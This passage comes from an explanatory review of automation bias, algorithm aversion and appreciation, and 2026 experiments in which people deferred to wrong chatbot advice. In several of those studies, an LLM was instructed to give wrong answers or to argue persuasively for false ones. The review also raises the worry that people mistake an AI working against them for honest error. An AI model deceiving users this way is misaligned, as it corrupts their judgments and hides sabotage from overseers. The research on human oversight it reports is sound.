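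- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

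The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Automation bias is an error by the person who decides, so Petraeus could be right about the final decision even if the reviewers relied too much on Maven. Palantir could also be right, because software can work as designed and still pass on a bad database entry. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

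Whether Minab is a case of automation bias depends on why nobody caught the error. Semafor reports that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target, with or without AI. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. Skipping such checks because Maven had recommended the target would be automation bias. But if reviewers skipped them because too few staff remained, the cause would be understaffing, and more scepticism about AI would not have protected the school.

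The pace of the strikes does not show how carefully reviewers checked this target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but many teams can work at once, and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before. The relevant evidence would be a record of what the reviewers opened before they approved this target, and the same record for targets they rejected and for strikes officers planned without Maven.

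## When people reject an algorithm and when they prefer one

In the experiments on automation bias, people accepted wrong output that they could have caught, but people can also do worse by refusing a machine's help. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

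Psychologists now use the two titles as names for opposite tendencies. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. The results conflict less than the names suggest, because the researchers put people in quite different situations.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They saw eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. The study went as follows:

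1. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. Over 15 applicants, one group saw how accurate their own forecasts were, another saw how accurate the model's were, and a third saw both. The fourth group skipped this stage.
2. Everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten new applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They could not mix the two.
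3. Participants made their ten forecasts.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, about how US states rank by number of airline passengers. It also happened when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce bets on that person, even though that person's mistakes were larger than the model's.

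Participants had not simply failed to see that the model was better. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. (In the smaller airline study, this last difference was within chance.)

Still, the admissions model was mediocre. Its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for participants. If the students' ranks were spread evenly, answering 50 every time would have given an average error of 25. Participants who thought poorly of the model after 15 forecasts were right, but they were wrong to expect to do better themselves.

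The airline model is harder to dismiss because its errors were about half as large as people's. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. People who had seen both its results and their own expected it to get 16 right and themselves nine. Their estimate for the model was closer to the truth, and on average they still expected it to beat them, but fewer of them bet on it than people who had seen no results. Among people who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

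### The weight people give to an algorithm's advice

In most of their experiments, Logg and colleagues used the judge-advisor design rather than asking people to choose between themselves and a model. They measured the weight of advice, which is 0.4 if someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and gives a final answer of 140.

Logg and colleagues gave everyone in an experiment the same advice, the average of earlier participants' answers. They told some participants that the advice came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

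| Task | Participants | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much a stranger would like a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In another experiment, 39 of 52 people chose to hear from an algorithm instead of another participant. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers who study judgement to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

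But people can prefer an algorithm to a person and still rely on it too little. Suppose everyone's errors are independent and equally large on average, with variance v, and the advice is the average of n people's guesses. Someone who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with an error variance of

(1 − w)² × v + w² × v / n

The best weight to give the average of n other people's guesses is w = n / (n + 1), which is 0.5 for one person's guess and 0.997 for an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses. Logg and colleagues gave 671 people one kind of advice or the other and told them how it had been produced. People gave the single person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's average a weight of 0.34. These weights were too low by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

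Professionals gave advice even less weight. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government. Both groups guessed a weight from a photograph and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. Members of the public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice whether or not it had that label, so they were reluctant to take advice in general rather than averse to algorithms in particular.

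When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. That result comes from only three questions, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyberattack in 2016, and one did on 29 December. By the scoring rule Logg and colleagues used, where lower is better, the three pieces of advice average 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. People who followed this advice probably did better only because their own first forecasts were even less accurate. With three other questions, people who ignored the advice might have made more accurate forecasts. But Dietvorst and colleagues mention an older study by Arkes and colleagues in which expertise also reduced reliance on an algorithm and led to worse results.

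### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation is that participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never learned how accurate the algorithm was. The researchers point out that people in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform also favoured it or were evenly split. On this view, people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see them make mistakes.

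In two newer preregistered studies, reported in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues showed people that an algorithm was good but imperfect. This should have produced aversion, but people still gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

The form of the decision may explain the difference. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 counts as appreciating it if others give a person's advice 0.30. If the same person had to rely entirely on either the algorithm or their own judgement, they might well choose their own and count as averse. This explanation fits Dietvorst and colleagues' later finding, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts.

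People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked 403 people, before they had seen any data, whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model's, but when it was their own, 66% did. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgement. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw the model err also turned away from it in favour of a stranger's estimate.

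Whether people prefer a human or an algorithm can depend on how each is described. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023) cites work by Hou and Jung in which preferences reversed when researchers changed only the descriptions. An "algorithm" may sound better than "another participant" but worse than "a doctor".

### What the meta-analyses found

The largest attempt to explain the conflict is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), which pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than a person at the task and that the task does not require attention to someone's individual circumstances.

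Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, so the average response to AI was less favourable than about 69% of responses to a human. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

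The explanation is plausible, but it was tested indirectly. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable people would think AI was at each task and how personal the task was. The theory also does not fully account for the airline studies. Ranking states by passenger numbers is impersonal, and participants who had seen the model's mistakes still expected it to beat them, yet they became less willing to use it.

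A second meta-analysis from the same year, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results on how consumers respond to AI. It found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which had shrunk to almost zero in the most recent studies. Effects were also smaller in more realistic experiments. It found the most negative responses to robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. The two meta-analyses may cover different mixes of tasks, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either result about robots.

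For human oversight, what people do matters more than what they think of AI in general, but most of this research measures opinions. Only 67 of the 440 consumer results concern behaviour. This could matter because Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was weaker in behaviour than in attitudes. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to act on it, but had no significant preference when they only evaluated advice as bystanders. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance, which may help explain why Logg and colleagues' participants accepted an algorithm's advice about a stranger's date.

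None of these averages shows whether people rely on AI appropriately. Preferring human advice is sensible when the human's advice is better, and a supervisor with no preference might still accept bad outputs and reject good ones.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Engineering psychologists had studied how people choose between relying on a machine and relying on themselves long before these experiments. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation supervised by Neville Moray, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could control parts of it by hand or switch on automatic controllers, which sometimes developed faults. The operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their ability to control the plant by hand.

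Lee and Moray concluded that operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and to take over when it does not. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. These figures probably overstate the influence of trust and self-confidence, because the model also included individual biases, and models of this type usually predict behaviour partly from earlier behaviour.

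Dietvorst and colleagues also asked for both ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting one from the other in their first study gives:

| Results participants had seen | Confidence in model | Confidence in self | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 | +0.34 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 | +0.70 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 | −0.11 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | −0.03 |

The difference disappeared in the two groups that had seen the model's results, the same groups that turned away from it. Almost all of the change came from lower confidence in the model. Lee and Moray's rule still needs an adjustment, because the model had to seem clearly better before most people would use it. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human. People rated their confidence after betting, so some may have adjusted their ratings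 to justify their choice.

The second study gives better evidence that self-confidence itself matters. All 206 participants saw both sets of results. Some earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, some for forecasts within five, and the rest earned more the smaller their average error was. People with the 20-percentile target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20, versus 2.67 for the others) but about equally confident in the model. They were also less likely to bet on the model, although the difference from the five-percentile group was only borderline significant. The generous target made success feel easier, and Moore and Healy's quizzes showed that people tend to overplace themselves on easy tasks. Because the researchers assigned the payment rules at random, differences in people's ability cannot explain the result.

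This avoids the circularity in He and colleagues' experiment with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer less often. If overconfidence makes people rely too little on AI, though, reducing it should improve their decisions. He and colleagues tried to reduce it with a tutorial.

### A tutorial that seemed to help some people and harm others

The tutorial consisted of four logic questions. After answering each one with the AI's advice, participants learned the right answer and, if they had got it wrong, why their choice was wrong. He and colleagues then compared scores on the six questions before the tutorial with scores on six similar ones afterwards:

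| First self-estimate | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |

The improvement among people who had overestimated themselves was not statistically significant, but the decline among those who had underestimated themselves was. When people in the second group had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 72% of the time before the tutorial and 30% afterwards. He et al. suggest that learning how well they had really done may have led these people to think, wrongly, that they were better than the AI. That does not fit their behaviour very well, because they switched to the AI's answer in about the same share of disagreements as before (47%, then 48%), but were worse at choosing when to switch.

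Luck could explain much of this, just as it can inflate the Dunning-Kruger effect. He et al. used scores on the first six questions to form the groups. People who got lucky on those questions were more likely to be classed as having underestimated their score, and they would probably have done worse on the next six even without a tutorial.

Luck matters a great deal in a test this short. A person with a 57% chance of getting each question right, which was the average in the experiment, has a standard deviation of

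√(0.57 × 0.43 / 6) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. The two groups were 27 points apart before the tutorial and only four points apart after it, which is roughly what one would expect if luck had created most of the gap. Across all participants, scores on the second set did not differ significantly between those who had the tutorial and those who did not. He and colleagues think that benefits and harms cancelled out, but the tutorial may simply have had little effect on anyone's decisions.

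The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such tutorials help overconfident people and harm modest ones. The possible harm is still a reason to test any training on people who already rely on AI well, not only on those who need it.

### Following an AI against one's own judgement

Overconfident people may ignore good advice, but other people distrust their own judgement when they shouldn't. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed other people as well as themselves.

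In the experiment, the researchers used a trust game they had outlined in *Overtrust in Algorithms*. A player can keep a sum of money, say €10, or hand it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the researchers triple it to €30, and the partner either returns half or keeps everything. The player sees how the partner behaved in earlier rounds and, in one round, also gets advice labelled as coming from an expert or an AI.

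A player who hands over the €10 gets back either €15 or nothing, so investing is profitable on average only if the chance that the partner will share is above two-thirds. If the partner has shared in one round out of four, and that record is a good guide, a player who follows advice to invest can expect to get back €3.75. Bad advice can also hurt the partner. If the player follows advice to keep the money when the partner would have shared, the player misses out on a €5 profit and the partner misses out on €15.

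Overconfidence cannot explain why people followed such advice against their own assessment. By Lee and Moray's rule, their trust in the AI must have exceeded their self-confidence, yet they had no record of its performance to support that trust. Like Logg and colleagues' participants, they had never seen it make a mistake.

The effect may not be robust, however. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, used a simplified version of the game and found that people followed advice presented as ChatGPT's no more often than another participant's. The study had 71 participants, short of its target of at least 104, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24. Experiments with chatbots that give wrong advice test this kind of deference more directly.

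Learning how accurate an AI is can correct misplaced trust in it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read game show transcripts and judged who was lying, with help from an AI. When the AI was poor and they did not know it, they did worse than they could have done alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers told them how accurate it was. A good AI improved their judgements whether or not they knew its accuracy.

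Information about performance therefore helped people stop following a bad AI in the lie-detection study, but in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies it led people to abandon a model that forecast better than they did. The way the information was presented may explain the difference. The lie-detection researchers disclosed the AI's overall effectiveness, while Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants one forecast after another and left them to work out the model's overall accuracy. An experiment by You and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, supports this explanation. People preferred an algorithm's advice less strongly when they saw its past performance as a series of separate results than when they saw the average.

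## Experiments in which a chatbot gives wrong advice

In most experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation, the algorithm gave people only a number or ranking. A chatbot also explains its answers, and it can explain wrong ones as fluently as right ones. In 2026, three groups of researchers controlled when a chatbot was wrong and measured what people did with its advice.

People often followed the wrong advice, and getting an answer from the chatbot made them more confident even when the answer was wrong. But because the researchers arranged the errors, the experiments don't directly show how much harm deferring to chatbots does in ordinary use, where chatbots may be right far more often.

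### Reasoning problems with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each problem has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents when asked for the price of the ball, but the answer is five cents.

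In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on the same screen, to use as much as they liked or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the obvious but wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. The people who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems.

| | Correct answers, all problems | Followed the chatbot, when consulted |
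|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 79.8% |

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence in their answers at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

The 80% figure covers only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot. Constantin (2026) omits this in a news report, *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, and gives 80% as the share of wrong AI answers that people accepted. People didn't consult the chatbot on 47% of the problems for which it would have given a wrong answer. Including those problems, they followed its wrong answers about 42% of the time.

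Even the 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record an answer before the advice, so they could not count these cases. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that people did as well on problems where they ignored the chatbot as the group without one. Their accuracy when they consulted it and it was wrong would then be

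(31.5 − 0.472 × 45.8) / 0.528 = 18.7%

When people consulted the chatbot, wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy from about 46% to 19%, a loss of about 27 correct answers in every 100. People followed the wrong advice in 80 of every 100 cases, but in about 53 of those 80 they would probably have been wrong without it. The same calculation for right advice gives an accuracy of 92%, a gain of 46 correct answers in every 100. If weaker reasoners consulted the chatbot more often, all three accuracy figures are too high, but the estimated loss of 27 and gain of 46 don't change.

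### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and lets it override their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the thinking. Nave's example of offloading, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is using a calculator for the arithmetic while doing the reasoning oneself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, uses both their term and their distinction.

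When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified each case by the person's answer. Following the chatbot counted as surrender, and rejecting its answer and getting the problem right counted as offloading. Across all three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender, 19.7% were offloading, and in the other 7.1% people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong. These figures show over-reliance, but they do not measure how much people thought before accepting the answer. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who had already settled on the same wrong answer.

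Some indirect evidence suggests that thinking harder helped. Across the experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy less among people who enjoy effortful thinking or who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test. But people who are good at these problems may have already known the right answer. People who reported more trust in AI followed more of the wrong answers.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

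In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a time limit did not clearly make people more willing to accept the chatbot's wrong advice, although the researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely on it more. The 485 participants could consult the chatbot on every problem except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without. The limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33% on the problem without the chatbot, and from 52% to 39% on the others.

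Time pressure mainly made it harder to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. In the combined data, people under time pressure replaced wrong advice with the right answer in 6% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure. They replaced it with another wrong answer in 14% of cases, about 8 points more. When the chatbot was right, people under time pressure who used it at least twice got 71% of problems right, compared with 33% for people without a chatbot.

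The third experiment, with 450 participants, tested whether incentives and feedback would help them do better. About half received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told whether each answer was right as soon as they submitted it.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
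| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with payment and feedback rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, so they did not just become more suspicious of everything. This kind of change raised the score in the example of 100 cases. But Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their results don't show which one helped. Much of the improvement was also unrelated to how people used the chatbot, because accuracy rose by 22 points on the problem they answered without it.

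Wrong advice lowered accuracy more for the people with payment and feedback. Their accuracy was 19 percentage points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none, compared with 12 points for the others, because they got more answers right without it. Overall, with the chatbot wrong about half the time, it didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63% with it and 64% without it, while the others did seven points better with it. These comparisons are imprecise because each person did only one problem without the chatbot.

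This experiment also measured participants' confidence in each answer. Confidence averaged 82% with the chatbot available and 78% without, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, an answer given with ten points more confidence had 22% higher odds of being right, which would raise a 50% chance to 55%, for example.

### Film questions that people could decline to answer

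Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer every problem, so they could not indicate when they didn't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that allowed this response. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Little online text describes such details, so a language model trained mainly on text is likely to make up an answer. The model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

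Participants could decline a question by leaving it blank or writing "I don't know", and the researchers counted even a tentative guess as an answer. In Study 1a, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stored replies from Study 1a instead. In Study 1b, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with AI declined 3%.

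Participants in these two studies lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they had little reason to decline once they had an answer to type. In the next three studies, half of the participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 3 and 4, they saw a reminder of these rules at every question. Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically.

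| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among those not paid for accuracy, the average rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If these ratings can be read as percentages, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average, since they got 28% right, but people with AI were overconfident, since they got 10% right.

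### What payment changed

Paying people made them consult the AI slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. People with AI also got more answers right when they were paid. In Study 4 they could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, so those who were paid must have rejected it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, and doing so could account for some of the improvement.

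Payment had much less effect on people's willingness to admit ignorance. Among those with AI, it made no clear difference to how often they declined to answer in Study 2. In Studies 3 and 4 it raised that rate by about six points, still far below the rate without AI. Their confidence also hardly changed and was 73.5 with payment. Payment had a similar effect on declining with and without AI, although the researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect.

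The paid groups are the better test of judgement because they lost money for wrong answers. A wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, so answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, paid participants with AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of six cents per question, so they would have done better to decline every question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question. The sums were small, though, and larger ones might have made people more careful.

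The unpaid participants seem to have copied nearly all of the chatbot's replies. Two of the 18 stored replies, about a white football uniform and a green turtle, were acceptable under the researchers' scoring key. Someone who copied every reply would score 11% on average, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. People certainly lost right answers, but some of these may have been lucky guesses. The scoring key accepted "a car" as the vehicle a character drives, and green, brown or blue as the turtle's colour. A participant who had never seen either film could easily have got both right. Giving up a guess for an answer that looks researched is more reasonable than giving up something one knows.

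### An adviser with a track record

The participants in the film studies never learned that the AI was unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people would stop following a bad adviser if they had time to find it out. They used two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, on which people working alone did no better than chance. The experiments worked like this:

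1. The participant answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer.
2. The participant discussed four of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was an LLM with instructions to argue for a particular answer, true or false. For some participants it was right every time, and for others it was wrong every time. (Some experiments also had an adviser that was right half the time.)
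3. In the groups with feedback, the participant learned the correct answer after each conversation.
4. The participant discussed a fifth question, on which the adviser always disagreed with their original answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 students received feedback, and the fifth question was one they had been unsure about. On that question, 95% switched to the adviser's answer when the adviser had always been right, and 61% switched when it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, 128 students followed the same procedure without feedback. This time 90% switched when the adviser had always been right and 89% when it had always been wrong, even though the instructions had warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

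Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Half of them had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. This time the fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows how often the conversations succeeded:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
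|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they followed the adviser with the good record much more often than the one that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the difference could have been due to chance, and if anything people followed the adviser that was always wrong more often. Evidently, people could not tell how reliable an adviser was just by talking to it.

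Everyone in the table began with the right answer, and the adviser argued against it. Among people who had seen the adviser get four out of four right, and so had good reason to trust it, 67% gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. Without feedback, only 38% did. Feedback on past answers protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to one that had been right until then. Somebody overseeing an AI system that works well on routine cases and fails on an unusual one is in much the same position.

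Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the LLM started high and fell when feedback showed that it was wrong. This fits the experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people thought well of a model until they saw its mistakes.

### Noticing errors without acting on them

People sometimes noticed that an adviser was unreliable and followed it anyway. In Experiment 2, without feedback, people rated the adviser that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right (4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they were equally likely to follow either on the last question. In Experiment 1, people rated the bad adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had just taken its advice. An organisation that surveyed its staff's trust in an AI system could therefore conclude that they were suitably sceptical even if they were following its bad advice.

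Participants were also unsure why the adviser was wrong. When it had been wrong every time, people in Experiment 1 thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers. It had in fact been instructed to do so. Jones and colleagues worry that people might mistake signs that an AI system is working against them for ordinary errors, and respond with too little caution.

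Confidence in one's own answer gave some protection against wrong advice. Jones and colleagues combined the experiments and estimated that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, compared with about one point for people who were 50% confident. The protection is limited because people mostly consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, and because confident people are often wrong. In these experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly on their own, but were no better at resisting wrong advice.

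### Language models and human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When participant and adviser disagreed on the first question, before the adviser had a track record, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 50% of the time.

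A good record also helped the LLM much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, the LLM persuaded 90% of people if its earlier advice had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The LLM's advantage probably came more from the quality of its arguments than from any preference for machines. The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was a human or an LLM. Almost everyone with the LLM guessed correctly, but people with a human adviser were evenly split, and those who thought they were talking to an AI were about as likely to change their minds as those who didn't. The LLM's messages were about four times as long as the humans', which may have helped, since longer explanations make readers more confident in an answer. It also used mathematics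 in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. In Experiment 3, conversations had also persuaded people more often than the one-line hints (42% versus 17%).

The human advisers were at a disadvantage because they were not experts and had to defend whatever answer the researchers gave them, which about half the time was the opposite of their own. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The 83% and 65% therefore compare a well-informed persuader with a poorly informed one, and a physics teacher might have matched the LLM.

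### Whether following the chatbot was rational

Following a source that is usually right is sensible, even though it sometimes leads to mistakes. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong to rule out this defence. They argue that people's refusal to admit ignorance cannot have been sensible delegation, since the tool was unreliable.

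That conclusion is premature, because the participants did not know the AI was unreliable. It was an unnamed tool with no track record, so they could judge it only by their experience of other chatbots. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the vehicle question wrong, but about 13 of the 18 replies, or 72%, were right by the researchers' scoring key. If the participants had been using one of these models, their 76% confidence in the answers they copied would have been about right. The 72% figure is rough because each model answered each question only once, but it makes the participants' confidence look much more reasonable.

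Shaw and Nave's results can show how good a chatbot has to be before people benefit from having it. Let r be the share of problems that it gets right. If people use it as they did in the first experiment,

share of correct answers = 31.5% + r × 39.5%

This is higher than the 45.8% that people managed alone if r is above 36%. The next table compares that with what people would score by copying every answer:

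| Chatbot right on | Working alone | Using it as participants did | Copying every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of problems | 46% | 41% | 25% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |

Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore raised people's scores by about five points. People who behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would rely on it far too little, mostly because they would not open it on nearly half of the problems, though they would probably consult a better chatbot more often. A chatbot has to be more accurate to help people who do well without it. It would have to be right more than about 53% of the time to help the group with payment and feedback, who got 64% right on their own.

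This defence is limited because it depends on how reliable a chatbot is on the question at hand, while people mostly know how well it has done on other questions. Lack and colleagues point out that people tend to take success at one task as evidence of wider competence. This works fairly well for judging people, whose abilities often carry over between tasks, but it is riskier with an AI model. A chatbot that has correctly summarised the plots of a hundred films may still make up the colour of a turtle. It is also unlikely to warn the user, because language models seldom answer "I don't know".

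Users could learn where a chatbot fails if they found out when it was wrong, but Jones and colleagues argue that they often don't find out. People ask about things they don't already know. Advice about money or a career may take years to show results, which also depend on much else. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer. The immediate, clear feedback that participants got in these experiments is therefore unusual, and it may be least available for the decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

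### Errors that get through

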